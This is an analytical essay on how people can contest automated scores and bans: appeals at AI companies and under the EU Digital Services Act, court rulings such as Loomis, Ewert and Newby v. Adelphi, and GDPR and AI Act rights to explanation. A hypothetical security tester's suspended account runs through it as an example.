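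An older Anthropic form had fields for a name, email addresses and a message. Maya could describe her contract in such a message, but neither company says what would persuade a reviewer that a client had authorised her work. The help pages also don't cover whether the reviewer sees the classifier's score or whether a second person checks a refusal.

Maya may at least be able to get her own records. Anthropic lets banned users export their data, although it may restrict the export depending on the violation. If the export showed requests made when she was not using the account, it would support a claim that someone else had used it. OpenAI asks for the dates of a suspected break-in for the same reason.

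When Anthropic pauses an organisation because of unusual activity, a member whose own account is in good standing can click a button to request a review of the organisation. Someone who has received a warning but not a ban can dispute the warning by email.

### Notice before any challenge

All of these routes depend on users knowing that the company has acted against them. *After backlash, Anthropic says its AI will now tell users* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that when Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026, the service passed some requests about advanced AI development to a less capable model. The company had disclosed this in a 319-page safety document, but it did not notify people when it flagged their requests.

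AI researchers objected, and the next day Anthropic announced that users would see whenever a flagged request went to the older model, Claude Opus 4.8. Developers who use the model through their own software would also receive a reason for each refusal. Anthropic apologised and said it had made "the wrong tradeoff", but it kept the restriction.

While the downgrade was silent, a researcher with a harmless request could easily have mistaken a poor answer for a limitation of Fable 5. Nobody in that position would have appealed, so a record of appeals would have been empty however often the classifier was wrong. The safety document allowed outsiders to criticise the general rule, but people need to be told that a particular request was downgraded before they can argue that the rule doesn't apply to it.

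Because a notice also reaches the people a safeguard is meant to stop, a service may be justified in withholding details of how its classifier works. This is a weaker reason to hide the decision itself, since harmless users then lose any chance to correct a mistake.

### Rebutting an estimate with a document

Challenges are simplest when a document can settle the question. If an updated estimate suggests a ChatGPT user may be under 18, OpenAI leaves the account open, turns on teen protections, and sends an email and a prompt to verify the user's age. Persona, an outside firm, checks the user's age and deletes the ID or selfie within seven days. OpenAI receives the date of birth or an age estimate, but not the ID.

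OpenAI also uses the teen version when it is not confident about somebody's age, so some adults will be placed there even if the system works as intended. They can keep using the service and verify their age later, so the mistake harms them less than a ban would. But TechRadar reports that adults placed in the teen version disliked having to hand over more personal information to prove the system wrong.

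A wrong age estimate has worse consequences on Claude, which is for adults only. According to SQ Magazine, Anthropic uses the age-verification firm Yoti, and one option is for software to estimate the user's age from a selfie. A 19-year-old who looks 16 could fail both the original estimate and this second one, whereas a passport would prove their age.

Sometimes the mistaken information comes from another company. Apple's and Google's app stores can report a user's age to Claude's mobile app. Anthropic tells users that it cannot correct a wrong age reported this way, so they have to contact Apple or Google. An appeal to Anthropic would fail even if its reviewer believed them.

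Anthropic also checks some users' identities. According to *Anthropic says Claude may want to see your ID* (2026), the company said this would let people flagged for possible fraud appeal instead of being banned outright. Anthropic's *Identity verification on Claude* asks for an original government photo ID, not a photocopy, digital ID or student card. A blurred photo can cause a failure, so users get several attempts and can then ask for help through a form. Biometric Update notes that the privacy policy did not specify what would trigger a document check.

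A document can also create a new problem for the person who supplies it. Meduza's *Claude users say their accounts were banned after verification* (2026) reports complaints from people who lost their accounts after verifying with Russian documents. The complaints do not prove why Anthropic banned them, but an earlier version of Anthropic's *Identity verification on Claude* listed "account creation from an unsupported location" among the reasons for a ban after verification. A passport shows citizenship, not location, so a Russian citizen living in Germany would also need to prove residence.

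Maya would have little use for any of these checks. A passport proves who she is, but not that a client hired her.

### Errors that came to light in other ways

On 5 June 2026, OpenAI announced that a fault had caused it to wrongly suspend some accounts. It restored access within three hours, according to Pulsetic's *Some users may experience issues accessing OpenAI accounts* (2026). Those users got their accounts back without having to win an appeal, so a count of successful appeals could miss all of these mistakes.

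One user in the forum thread *Account Deactivated* reported getting a ban email that day and then an automated rejection of their appeal. OpenAI's support staff had confirmed in the same thread that an issue had caused incorrect deactivations. It isn't clear whether this user's ban was one of them. If it was, the appeal record would show it as a ban that OpenAI had reviewed and found correct.

Meta has faced similar complaints on a larger scale. *Meta's AI moderation is wrongly banning accounts* (Constantin, 2026) recounts the case of Camille Hanson, who ran an English-teaching business on Facebook and Instagram with nearly a million followers. In March 2026, Meta flagged her accounts for deletion, citing fraud and deception. It rejected her appeal a week later and told her she could not request another review. More than 60,000 people have signed a petition asking Meta to explain its bans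 and have a human review appeals.

In another case, Meta deleted the accounts of Athenia Rodney, who runs a community group in New York, over alleged child exploitation material. Hackers had taken over her accounts. She sent identity documents, which can prove who owns an account but not who was using it. She also complained to a regulator, but nothing worked until the *New York Times* intervened.

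Meta replied that its new AI tools make 13% fewer mistakes than human staff and catch 10% more violations, and that its older tools had banned the five accounts the newspaper asked about. The claim about mistakes may be true, but its meaning depends on how Meta identifies them. If Meta counts successful appeals as mistakes, and AI also decides the appeals, a system that wrongly rejects more appeals will appear more accurate. A lower error rate can also produce more errors in total if the tools make more decisions. If staff made 100,000 mistakes in a million decisions, the new tools would make 87,000 in a million, but 174,000 in two million.

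A Google case in November 2026 ended more quickly. *A Google account ban just went viral* (Sharma, 2026) describes how a developer called Noah lost his Google account while trying to complete an ID check for Antigravity, the company's coding app. Millions of people saw his post about it, and Google restored the account within a day. The company called the suspension "a mistake on our part", blamed automated systems that look for hijacked accounts, and promised to let more people recover accounts by text message.

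As Sharma points out, Noah had a viral post and contact with somebody at Google DeepMind, while most people have only the appeal form. His case shows that the system can be wrong, but other users can't infer much from how quickly the mistake was corrected. Google has also said that a user who breaks the rules on Gemini or Antigravity normally loses access only to that service, and only after a warning. Limiting a ban this way reduces the harm of a false positive, though it doesn't make the flag more accurate.

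### Complaints under the EU's Digital Services Act

The largest collection of appeal figures comes from the Digital Services Act, an EU law that lets users challenge online services' decisions about their posts and accounts. Users can complain to the company and can also take the dispute to an independent out-of-court body. The European Commission's *Two years of Digital Services Act allows 50 million content moderation decisions* (2026) gives totals for the law's first two years. Maynard's *DSA Appeals, By the Numbers* adds up more recent figures from the companies' reports for the second half of 2025. Appeals Centre Europe's *Transparency Report* (2026) covers one of the out-of-court bodies in detail.

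| Type of case | Number | Decided for the user |
|---|---|---|
| Complaints to companies, first two years | 165 million | 30% |
| Complaints to companies, July–Dec 2025 | 45.3 million | 39%, fully or partly |
| All out-of-court bodies, July–Dec 2025 | 7,770 | 85% |
| Appeals Centre Europe, April 2025–March 2026 | 10,285 | 88% |
| The same, only cases where it saw the content | 2,907 | 59% |
| The same, only account suspensions where it saw the content | Fewer than 150 | 35% |

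Companies reverse contested decisions at very different rates. In late 2025, the online shop SHEIN reversed 93.5% of the decisions that users contested, TikTok 46.2% and YouTube 9.6%. These rates don't directly measure the companies' relative accuracy, because a disputed product listing is a very different case from a disputed video. Maynard suggests that shopping sites restore many listings on a second look. The 45.3 million excludes another 17.8 million complaints to Google Search, which did not report how they ended.

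Companies also influence who complains. In those six months, they suspended about 1.65 million users for repeatedly filing clearly unfounded complaints, and YouTube accounted for more than 1.5 million of these suspensions. Suspending users may be a sensible way to deal with spam, but it could also discourage honest users who don't know how strong their case is.

Much of users' success in the out-of-court figures comes from a procedural rule rather than from findings that companies were wrong. If a company doesn't supply the disputed content within 30 days, Appeals Centre Europe may decide for the user by default, as it did in 7,378 of its 10,285 decisions. A default doesn't establish that the user followed the rules. The centre decided for users in 88% of all its decisions, but in only 59% of those where it could examine the content. Defaults probably account for much of the 85% across all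 the bodies as well.

Account suspensions, the closest comparison to Maya's case, are the worst documented. Users brought more than 5,000 eligible suspension disputes, but the centre saw the relevant content in fewer than 150. Hughes (2026), the centre's chief executive, writes in *The DSA’s Sleeping Giant is Waking Up* that platforms are "unable or unwilling" to provide it in the vast majority of these cases. The 35% overturn rate therefore covers only the less than 3% of disputes in which platforms provided the content. They may have found it easier to do so when a suspension was easy to defend.

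In two TikTok cases, the reviewer could compare a specific post with a specific rule. The centre upheld the suspension of a Dutch user who had praised throwing a brick into somebody's apartment. It rejected a Romanian user's suspension for hate speech because the post did not degrade anyone from a protected group, and TikTok carried out the decision. Maya's appeal would be harder to decide because the same requests could come from an intruder or an authorised tester.

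Even a favourable decision may change nothing, since the bodies' rulings are not binding. In *State of Play of DSA Dispute Settlement*, Eder, Russo and colleagues look at another body, User Rights, where two of them work. TikTok carried out its recommended outcome in nearly 90% of cases, and Meta's platforms did so in about 13%. When User Rights could review the substance of a case, it found the platform's assessment wrong 72% of the time.

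These cases are also a tiny and unusual sample. In late 2025, users submitted about one out-of-court dispute for every 3,000 complaints that companies decided. People who persist that far may have stronger cases than most. Users can choose which body hears their dispute, and platforms pay the costs, so a body that often sides with users could attract more work. Both points make the 72% and the 59% poor estimates of how often platforms are wrong in general, though neither shows that the bodies' decisions are wrong.

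### What Maya can use

Appeal records can prove that a company makes mistakes and sometimes corrects them. They can also reveal a change that needs explaining, such as Anthropic's rise from 3.3% to 10.6%. Establishing how many bans were wrong also requires evidence about the bans that weren't appealed and about the reviewers' accuracy.

The 10.6% rate is for a group that mixes spammers, people in unsupported regions and perhaps adults mistaken for children, so it also isn't Maya's chance of winning an appeal. She should ask for the rate among security testers whose clients confirm their contracts, which could be several times higher.

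If someone with a score of 0.8 wins her appeal, the reversal doesn't show that the score was bad, since even a company with a perfectly calibrated model should expect many successful appeals.

If Maya loses her appeal, the company may treat the loss as confirmation that she is malicious. How strongly it supports that conclusion depends on how the reviewers decide. Suppose they examine new facts, and reject 98% of appeals from malicious users and 50% of appeals from harmless ones. A lost appeal then raises the probability that Maya is malicious from 80% to 89%. If the reviewers only follow the score, they reject harmless and malicious people with the same score equally often, and the probability stays at 80%.

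The company could make its records more useful to Maya by publishing reversals separately for each ban reason, along with the evidence that led to them. If the records showed that testers usually got their accounts back when their contracts were confirmed, she would know what to send.

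## Court rulings on scores used to sentence or punish one person

A person who loses an internal appeal can sometimes go to court. Judges in the United States and Canada have ruled on scores that affected a prison sentence, a prisoner's security level, teachers' jobs and a student's record. They have mostly examined how an institution tested or used the score and avoided deciding whether it was right for the person concerned.

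### A secret score at sentencing

Wisconsin prosecutors accused Eric Loomis of driving the car in a drive-by shooting. He denied it but pleaded guilty to two lesser charges, trying to flee a traffic officer and driving a car without its owner's consent. The sentencing judge received a report with scores from COMPAS, a commercial tool that estimates the risk of reoffending from a person's criminal file and an interview. COMPAS rates three kinds of risk from 1 to 10, and Loomis scored high on all three. The judge cited the assessment, the seriousness of the crime, and Loomis's history when he ruled out probation. He sentenced Loomis to six years in prison and five years of supervision.

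Loomis argued that using the score violated due process, the constitutional right to fair procedures. He objected that the calculation was secret, that the score described a group rather than him, and that it took his gender into account. In *State of Wisconsin v. Eric L. Loomis* (2016), the Supreme Court of Wisconsin rejected all these arguments but restricted how judges may use the tool.

Northpointe, the company behind COMPAS, would not disclose how it weighted the answers used to calculate Loomis's score. The court replied that Loomis had seen the same report as the judge. The report listed 21 questions and answers, including one showing that the police had arrested him 12 times, and he could have corrected any that were wrong. But knowing that all the answers are right doesn't show whether the company combined them sensibly.

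The court looked at some evidence of how the tool had performed on other people. A New York study had found it satisfactory. A 2007 review for California's prisons found no sound evidence that it predicted reoffending there. A 2010 study gave the general risk scale a value of 0.70, the conventional minimum, and found that the violence scale fell short. Such values usually measure how well a tool ranks people by risk, not its calibration. Nobody had completed a study of this kind in Wisconsin.

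The court largely accepted his point that COMPAS can identify groups of high-risk offenders but not "a particular high-risk individual". Wisconsin's prison department warned that a young, unemployed person with an early first arrest and past failures on supervision will get a medium or high violence score even if they have never committed a violent offence. The court concluded that judges could still use a score when sentencing an individual if they considered it alongside other facts and felt free to disagree with it. That puts a lot of trust in judges, given that most of the bail judges studied by Angelova and colleagues were no better than chance at choosing when to override an algorithm.

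People in the courtroom knew little about how COMPAS calculated its scores, as the dispute over gender shows. Loomis thought COMPAS treated being male as a risk factor. The state thought it assessed everyone the same way, then compared men with men and women with women. The court did not decide who was right, but it held that using gender made the tool more accurate and that Loomis had not proved the judge relied on gender.

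A score means something different when a tool ranks men and women separately than when it uses gender as a predictor. Suppose the tool gives a 10 to the riskiest tenth of men and the riskiest tenth of women, and 70% of those men reoffend but only 40% of those women do. A judge who thinks a 10 means the same risk for both will overestimate the women's risk. The court's argument about accuracy is a good reason to use gender as a predictor, but it justifies separate rankings only if the judge knows that the tool uses them. Loomis did not claim a breach of equal protection, the constitutional rule against unjustified unequal treatment, so the court did not decide that issue.

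### What Wisconsin judges may do with the score

After *Loomis*, a judge may consider a COMPAS score when diverting a low-risk offender from prison, setting the conditions of supervision, or assessing whether someone can be supervised safely in the community, though the score can't be the deciding factor in that last assessment. A judge may not use the score to decide whether to imprison someone or for how long, and must give reasons for the sentence that don't depend on it.

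Every sentencing report with a COMPAS score must now list these limits, along with five warnings:

- The company has kept the weighting of factors and the calculation of scores secret.
- The scores identify high-risk groups, not individuals.
- Some studies have raised the question of whether the tool classifies too many minority offenders as high-risk.
- The tool compares defendants with a national sample, and nobody has completed a validation study for Wisconsin.
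- The developers designed it for decisions about treatment, supervision and parole, not for sentencing.

The court wanted officials to update the list as new research appeared. Justice Shirley Abrahamson agreed with the result but would have required judges to discuss the tool's strengths and weaknesses on the record. She also criticised her colleagues for refusing a written submission from Northpointe when neither side's lawyers could answer many of the court's questions about COMPAS.

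The rule that a judge may consider a score but not let it determine the sentence is difficult to apply. If a judge is undecided between probation and prison, a high score may lead the judge to choose prison, and it has then determined the sentence. If a score could never change a sentence, there would be no reason to consider it. Chief Justice Patience Roggensack tried to clarify the rule by saying that judges may "consider" COMPAS but not "rely" on it, but that distinction does not help in a close case.

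Loomis's case was probably not a close one. The sentencing judge later said he would have imposed the same sentence without the score, and Loomis's own lawyer said he would not have challenged that sentence without the reference to COMPAS. Loomis's record makes the judge's statement believable, but people are generally bad at identifying what influenced them. Researchers in the Dane County trial could see that a score swayed the judge because staff hid it in half the cases. An ordinary sentencing offers no such comparison, so an appeal court that accepts a judge's word about a score's influence will rarely find that the score affected the sentence.

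### One disputed answer in a parole case

The Wisconsin court assumed that people could correct errors in their COMPAS answers. Glenn Rodríguez, a prisoner in New York State, tried to do that. The parole board refused to release him in July 2016, citing his high COMPAS risk score for misconduct in prison. He had a nearly perfect record of rehabilitation, according to an article in the AI Incident Database. In Washington Monthly's *Code of Silence* (2017), the lawyer Rebecca Wexler describes how he tried to find out where the score came from.

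Rodríguez compared his report with those of other prisoners. Some had been violent within the past two years but had low misconduct scores. Their evaluators had answered "no" to question 19, which asks for the evaluator's opinion, while his had answered "yes". According to a presentation in the New Mexico Legislature's *Transparency and Fairness in Algorithms and Criminal Justice* (2020), prison staff admitted giving COMPAS incorrect data about him.

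Rodríguez's comparison gave him good grounds for suspicion, but the other prisoners may also have differed from him in other ways that affected their scores. The company could have measured the effect of question 19 by rescoring his answers with only that one changed. If his score had dropped from high to low, the board would have known that its main concern depended on one person's opinion. Rodríguez could not run that test himself, and because the weights were secret, he could not calculate the effect either.

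He went back to the board the next year with the same uncorrected score and persuaded it to grant him parole anyway. He left prison in May 2017. No court ruled on the error, so his case shows how hard it can be to correct an input in practice but does not establish what the law requires.

### Teachers who could not check their scores

Secrecy hurt the institution more in *Houston Federation of Teachers v. Houston Independent School District*, a federal case in Texas. The school district rated teachers partly by comparing their students' improvement on tests with a statistical prediction. A private company, SAS, calculated the ratings and kept its method secret. Teachers with low ratings could lose their jobs.

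In May 2017 the judge ruled that the teachers' due process claim could go to trial, because they had no meaningful way to check that the company had calculated their scores correctly. Even a teacher who found a mistake had little hope of a prompt correction. The district said that changing one teacher's data would require rerunning the analysis for everyone, at considerable cost, and might change other teachers' scores.

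The judge did not order SAS to publish its method. He reasoned that a company may keep its secrets, but a public body may then be unable to use the product to dismiss people. He also rejected the teachers' separate argument that the scores were so inaccurate that using them was irrational, because the law allows public bodies to use quite crude measures. The district settled later that year and agreed not to use such scores to dismiss teachers while the scores remained unverifiable.

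The Houston teachers did better than Loomis, even though he faced prison. One reason is that Loomis could at least check his answers, and the sentencing judge had plenty of other evidence about him. Another is that the Houston judge only had to decide whether the teachers' claim deserved a trial, and the case settled before they had to prove it. The Houston case is therefore weaker authority against secret scores than its outcome suggests.

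### Tools that nobody had tested on the prisoner's group

Jeffrey Ewert is serving two life sentences in Canada for murder and attempted murder. He is Métis, one of the country's Indigenous peoples. The prison service used psychological and statistical tools in decisions about his security level, temporary absences and parole. He challenged five of these tools, including the Violence Risk Appraisal Guide. Their developers had tested them mostly on non-Indigenous people, and he argued that nobody had shown they were accurate for Indigenous prisoners.

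His expert witness was Stephen Hart, one of the psychologists who had calculated the much-criticised margins of error for individual offenders. Hart was more cautious in this case. He testified that cultural differences probably affected the tools' accuracy to some degree, but that he could not tell whether the effect was small enough to tolerate or very serious.

Ewert would have lost because of that uncertainty if he had needed to prove that the scores were wrong, as an appeal court thought he did. The Supreme Court of Canada held in *Ewert v. Canada* (2018) that he did not. Canadian law requires the prison service to "take all reasonable steps" to ensure that the information it uses about an offender is as accurate as possible. The majority held that this covers test scores as well as facts such as a person's age, so Ewert only had to prove that the service had not taken reasonable steps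 to check the tools.

He could do that. The service had known about the concern since 2000. It had researched the same problem in other tools and stopped using those for Indigenous prisoners, but it had done nothing to check these five. The court did not order a particular study, but said the service had to research whether the tools worked differently for Indigenous people if it wanted to keep using them.

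This is a sensible way to divide the burden of proof, since only the prison service has records on thousands of people. Two of the nine judges disagreed. They thought the law required only accurate record-keeping, such as writing down the correct test score, and that Ewert should have challenged specific decisions about him.

The court declared that the service had broken the law, but it cancelled none of the service's decisions about Ewert. He would have to start a new case to challenge any of them. His constitutional claims failed because there was no evidence that the tools overestimated Indigenous prisoners' risk.

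### What later research found

Canada's prison ombudsman, the Office of the Correctional Investigator, complained in its *Annual Report 2023-2024* (2024) that the Correctional Service of Canada had still not responded publicly six years after the ruling. The service has since described a series of studies on the scale it uses to set prisoners' initial security levels. That scale was not one of the five tools in the case, and the service's own researchers did the studies, although the ombudsman had asked for research by outside experts.

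The service commissioned one outside review of 91 studies of 22 tools. Most tools met the minimum standard for Indigenous people, but most also predicted less well for them than for others. The weakest were those that relied on facts a prisoner can't change, such as the number of past convictions.

One study supported a tool closely related to one Ewert had challenged. According to Public Safety Canada's *Evaluation of Risk Assessment Tools for Indigenous Individuals*, researchers tested two scales for men convicted of sexual crimes.

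| Tool | Indigenous men: number and C statistic | White men: number and C statistic | Match with actual reoffending among Indigenous men |
|---|---|---|---|
| Static-99R | 375; 0.66 | 848; 0.72 | Good |
| Static-2002R | 101; 0.61 | 416; 0.72 | Predictions too high |

The researchers concluded that Static-99R was fit for use with Indigenous men and that Static-2002R was not, but warned that their sample of 101 men was small. Static-99R was calibrated for Indigenous men but somewhat worse at separating those who reoffended from those who didn't. A prisoner who asks for a tool to be validated for his group may therefore learn that it is calibrated for them, which strengthens the case for using it on him. Maya would take the same risk by asking for an audit of security testers.

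### An essay with a score of 100%

In November 2024 Orion Newby, a first-year student with autism at Adelphi University in New York State, submitted a history essay he had worked on with a university tutor. Turnitin, a program that looks for machine-written text, gave it an AI score of 100%. His professor gave him a zero and reported him. Newby denied using AI, and his parents ran the essay through two other detectors, which both classified it as human-written. The university's academic integrity officer upheld the charge and ordered him to attend a plagiarism workshop. The same officer then rejected his appeal.

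Newby sued, and in January 2026 Judge Randy Sue Marber cancelled both decisions and ordered the university to clear his record. Two law firms' summaries give different impressions of her reasons. Steptoe's emphasises the university's failure to consider his evidence, and mentions that she refused to dismiss the case but not that she then decided it in his favour. Liebert Cassidy Whitmore's *Court Rules That University Must Expunge Record For Student* (2026) links her finding that the charge had no valid basis to both the ignored detector results and an email from the professor.

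In the opinion (*Newby v. Adelphi University*, on FindLaw), the judge based that finding on the professor's email to Newby. The professor wrote that he had expected the integrity office to reach its own decision, and that its system seemed to treat students as responsible unless they contested the charge again. He encouraged Newby to object. The judge thought the email undermined the accusation, though the professor seems to be expressing surprise at the procedure more than withdrawing the charge.

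She then found that the university had broken its own rules. It had not given Newby the chance to have an adviser of his choice. The officer had not considered the other detectors' results, and an appeal to the person who made the original decision was not meaningful. She did not rule on whether Turnitin is reliable. Newsday reports that the university had called it reliable and accurate in its court papers. After losing, the university told the newspaper it was evaluating the decision.

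### What the detectors could have proved

The judge was right to care about the ignored results, because they could have mattered a great deal. Turnitin's 100% estimates how much of the text a machine wrote, not the probability that the student cheated. Calculating a probability requires the detector's error rates and the base rate. Newsday reports that Turnitin advertises accuracy of 96% or higher, depending on the text. Suppose it is right about 96% of machine-written essays and 96% of human ones, and that machines wrote 100 of 1,000 essays. It would flag 96 of the machine-written essays and 36 of the 900 human ones, so about 73% of its flags would be correct.

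If the other two detectors are just as accurate, a "human-written" result from either one is 24 times as likely for a human essay as for a machine-written one (0.96 divided by 0.04). If all three also make their mistakes independently, two such results reduce the odds that a machine wrote the essay from 96:36 to about 1:216, a probability of about 0.5%.

The real effect would probably be much smaller because detectors look for similar patterns in text and are likely to make some of the same mistakes. Free detectors may also be less accurate. Parents could try ten programs and submit only the two most favorable results, so a reviewer should choose the detectors in advance and run them on some writing the student did under supervision. These problems are reasons to examine the evidence rather than disregard it, and the officer had not considered it.

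Detectors can also be less accurate for some groups. Steptoe cites a 2023 study by Liang and others in which detectors consistently mistook writing by non-native English speakers for AI text. A student from that group could make Ewert's argument and ask the university to show that the detector works for people like them. Newby's case did not test that argument.

Universities can also accuse students without using a detector. Steptoe describes the case of Haishan Yang, a doctoral student whom the University of Minnesota expelled over an exam. His professor thought the answers differed from his earlier writing and included ideas from outside the course. A federal court dismissed his claim in October 2025 because he had received detailed notice, an advocate, a chance to present evidence and an appeal. Newby won largely because he had not received some of these protections. Neither court decided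 who or what had written the text.

### Which grounds succeeded

| Ground of challenge | Case | Result |
|---|---|---|
| A wrong input | Rodríguez | No correction; the board later released him anyway |
| No validation for the person's group | Ewert | Succeeded, but cancelled no decision about him |
| No way to verify the calculation | Loomis | Failed, but the court required a warning |
| No way to verify the calculation | Houston teachers | Went far enough to produce a settlement |
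| The score describes a group | Loomis | Failed, but the court limited the score's use |
| Use of gender | Loomis | Failed |
| Unfair procedure | Newby | Succeeded; the university had to clear his record |
| The number is wrong for this person | None | No ruling |

Procedural arguments helped people most directly. A judge can tell that a university broke its own rules without knowing how a detector works. But a better procedure can lead to the same result. Adelphi could have given Newby an adviser and a different official for his appeal and still found against him.

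Ewert's ground depends more on statistics and is slower, but it could help many more people, since a failed validation study would affect every Indigenous prisoner the service had scored with that tool. A wrong input should be the easiest ground, because one answer on a form is much simpler to check than a model. Rodríguez's experience suggests that a right to correct the data is of limited use unless somebody also has to recalculate the score.

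The empty last row fits the mathematical result that no one can verify an individual probability from records of people observed only once. It does not mean that the scores were right, because courts usually decide no more than they need to. Newby's essay is different, because drafts or a tutor's testimony could in principle show who or what wrote it.

### Few cases, under different laws

A handful of cases cannot show how often any of these challenges would succeed. The people who brought them also had unusual persistence or resources. Newby's mother told Newsday that the family had spent six figures on legal costs to remove a workshop and a violation from his record. Ewert first complained in April 2000 and won his declaration 18 years later. A union backed the Houston teachers. Most people with a wrong score probably accept it, never learn about it, or settle without a ruling. Hill and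 Wolfe note in their article *Ewert v. Canada* that the public glimpses such decisions in prisons only through lawsuits like his.

These cases also rest on different legal rules. Ewert relied on a Canadian law about prisoners' information, which may have no equivalent elsewhere. Loomis and the Houston teachers relied on due process under the US Constitution, which restricts governments but generally not private companies. Adelphi is private, but New York courts require private universities to follow their own disciplinary rules. Maya's company is neither a government nor a university, so she could not simply copy any of these claims. To force it to explain or reconsider her 0.8, she would need a right under her contract with it or a law that applies to private businesses.

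## Legal rights to see, correct and contest a score

In the European Union, the main law Maya could use against a private company is the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which governs how organisations use information about people. It would cover her if she lives in the EU and the company offers its service there. The United States has no general federal equivalent, but its Fair Credit Reporting Act (FCRA) of 1970 gives people rights over reports that certain companies compile about them for lenders, employers and others.

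### What Maya can demand in the EU

| Step | GDPR article | What Maya could ask for |
|---|---|---|
| Notice | 13 and 14 | Whether the company makes automated decisions about its users |
| Access | 15 | A copy of the data it holds on her, including her logged requests and the 0.8 |
| Explanation | 15 | How it got from those data to 0.8 |
| Correction | 16 | Removal of requests that somebody else sent, and a note of her client's authorisation |
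| Human review | 22 | A person who considers her side and can lift the suspension |
| Reasoned answer | 12 | A reply within a month, with reasons if the company refuses |

The company can take two more months over a complicated request. If it refuses, it must tell Maya that she can complain to a data protection authority or go to court.

She should ask for her data before she argues her case. The rights to access and correction apply to almost any data about her. The right to human review, and usually the right to an explanation, depend on whether the suspension counts as an automated decision under Article 22.

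### When a probability counts as a decision

Article 22 applies to a decision about a person that rests "solely on automated processing" and has legal effects or affects the person in a similarly significant way. It prohibits such a decision unless it is necessary for a contract with the person, EU or national law authorises it, or the person has explicitly consented to it. A company that relies on the contract or on consent must still let the person put their side to a human and contest the decision. A law that authorises automated decisions must include its own safeguards.

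In *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) decided how this applies to probabilities. A lender had refused a loan to a woman, called OQ in the judgment, after SCHUFA, a private German credit agency, sent it negative information about her. She asked SCHUFA for her data and asked it to erase entries she said were wrong. SCHUFA told her the score and outlined its method, but kept the factors and their weights secret. It also said that its clients made the actual decisions.

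If the CJEU had accepted that last argument, OQ might have had no way to get an explanation. SCHUFA would not have owed her one because it had decided nothing, and the lender could not have given one because it didn't know how SCHUFA had calculated the score. The court avoided this by holding that producing the probability is itself an automated decision if another company "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to make, keep or end a contract. According to the German court, banks almost always refused the loan when the score was too low.

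The ruling doesn't specify how strong the influence has to be. A bank that refuses 70% of people with low scores might or might not qualify. Even a 95% refusal rate might not reflect the score's influence, since the bank's staff might have reached the same conclusion from the same unpaid debts without the score. An overseer could compare applicants just above and just below the bank's cutoff. If refusals jump from 20% to 95% between people with nearly identical records, the score probably determines the outcome.

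The CJEU left the German court to decide whether a German law validly authorised SCHUFA's scoring, and did not find that OQ's score was wrong. That law allows companies to use a probability of someone's future behaviour only if the data used to calculate it are demonstrably relevant under a scientifically recognised statistical method. The CJEU added that any law authorising such scoring must require appropriate statistical procedures and measures to keep the risk of errors low. A regulator could reasonably ask for evidence of calibration on that basis, although the ruling doesn't mention calibration.

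### What the company has to explain

In a second case, *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (CJEU, 2025), an Austrian phone company refused a customer, CK, a €10-a-month contract after the credit assessment firm Dun & Bradstreet had rated her as not creditworthy. The firm told her that it had given certain facts about her equal weight, but the score it showed her indicated very good credit. This explanation gave her little help in contesting the refusal because it didn't match the rating behind it.

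An Austrian court ruled in 2019 that the firm had not told CK enough, but officials in Vienna declined to enforce the ruling. Another court appointed an expert, who proposed that the firm disclose her data, the formula, the value it gave her for each factor, and the ranges of data that receive the same value. The expert also wanted a list of scores the firm had calculated with the same rule over about a year, so that CK could check whether the explanation was true.

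The CJEU set a different standard, holding that a person has a right to an explanation of the "procedure and principles actually applied" to their data, in a form they can understand. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed list of every step meets that standard on its own. A company can't refuse to explain its system because it is complicated. The court suggested that it might be enough to tell the person how far different data would have changed the result. If the real assessment of CK differed from the one she received, the firm had to explain that too.

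Dun & Bradstreet had also argued that its method was a trade secret. The CJEU held that a company making this argument must give the disputed information to the data protection authority or a court, which then weighs both sides' interests and decides how much the person may see. Austria could not keep its rule that trade secrets generally override a person's right of access.

This is fairer than the secrecy Loomis faced, but it is slow. CK was still arguing about a €10 phone contract more than five years after winning her first ruling.

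### An explanation that could expose a mistake

Suppose Maya's company tells her how her score would have changed if her record had been different.

| Change to Maya's record | Score |
|---|---|
| None | 0.80 |
| Remove 12 requests sent on one night in May | 0.35 |
| Make her account three years old instead of three months | 0.74 |
| Add a client's confirmed authorisation | 0.80 |

She can check the first change. If she was on a flight that night and the login came from a device she has never owned, somebody else probably sent those 12 requests, and the company should remove them. The age of her account is correct, so she can't dispute it. The last row shows that the model doesn't account for authorisation, so a reviewer can treat her contract as new evidence without counting it twice.

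A vaguer answer, such as "we considered your activity and account history", could be true and still give her nothing to dispute. The company could also pick changes that make its score look sensible, so Maya should name the ones she wants it to test.

The right to correction works best for facts that someone can check, such as who sent a request. She can also ask the company to complete a record that leaves out her client's permission. After a correction, she should ask the company to recalculate the score. The 0.8 itself is much harder to call inaccurate, since it is compatible with her being harmless.

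Even a complete and honest explanation would not show whether the scores are calibrated for security testers. A data protection authority can demand the personal data and other information it needs for its work, so it could run the audit she can't. If it rejects her complaint, a court can review that decision in full.

### Whether a ban is significant enough

The GDPR's preamble gives two examples of significant decisions: the automatic refusal of an online credit application, and online recruitment with no human involved. CK used these rights over a contract for only €10 a month, although the CJEU was not asked whether losing it was significant.

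A closer precedent is an April 2023 ruling in which the Amsterdam Court of Appeal applied Article 22 to Uber's deactivation of drivers' accounts over suspected fraud. The drivers had lost paid work, and Uber could not show that its staff had more than a symbolic role in the decisions.

The same type of ban could fall under Article 22 for one user and not for another. Maya would have a good argument that it applies if she needs her account to earn a living, but someone who tried a free chatbot once and can easily switch would have a weak one.

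The company might reply that the suspension was not solely automated because an employee confirmed it. Maya should then ask what the employee looked at, how long the review took, and how often reviewers lift a flag. If staff spend ten seconds on each case and confirm 4,990 of every 5,000 flags, the employee's approval has very little influence on the outcome. *OQ v Land Hessen* supports looking at how much a score actually influences a decision, but it may not settle this question, because the CJEU was worried about people losing protection when one company calculates a score and another uses it. Maya's company does both.

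The company could also argue that automated suspensions are necessary for its contract with users. Maya could answer that it may need to act automatically at first but has no such need when it decides an appeal. Even if the company relies on the contract, she keeps her right to human review. The GDPR's preamble mentions fraud prevention and the security of a service as purposes for which a law may authorise automated decisions, so a company can't claim security as an exception by itself.

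### A right to explanation in the AI Act

Article 22 of the GDPR doesn't cover decisions in which a human plays a real part. Article 86 of the EU's AI Act covers many of these. It lets a person ask whoever used a high-risk AI system to explain the system's role in a decision and the decision's main elements. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects that the person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. Article 86 applies only where other EU law doesn't already provide this right.

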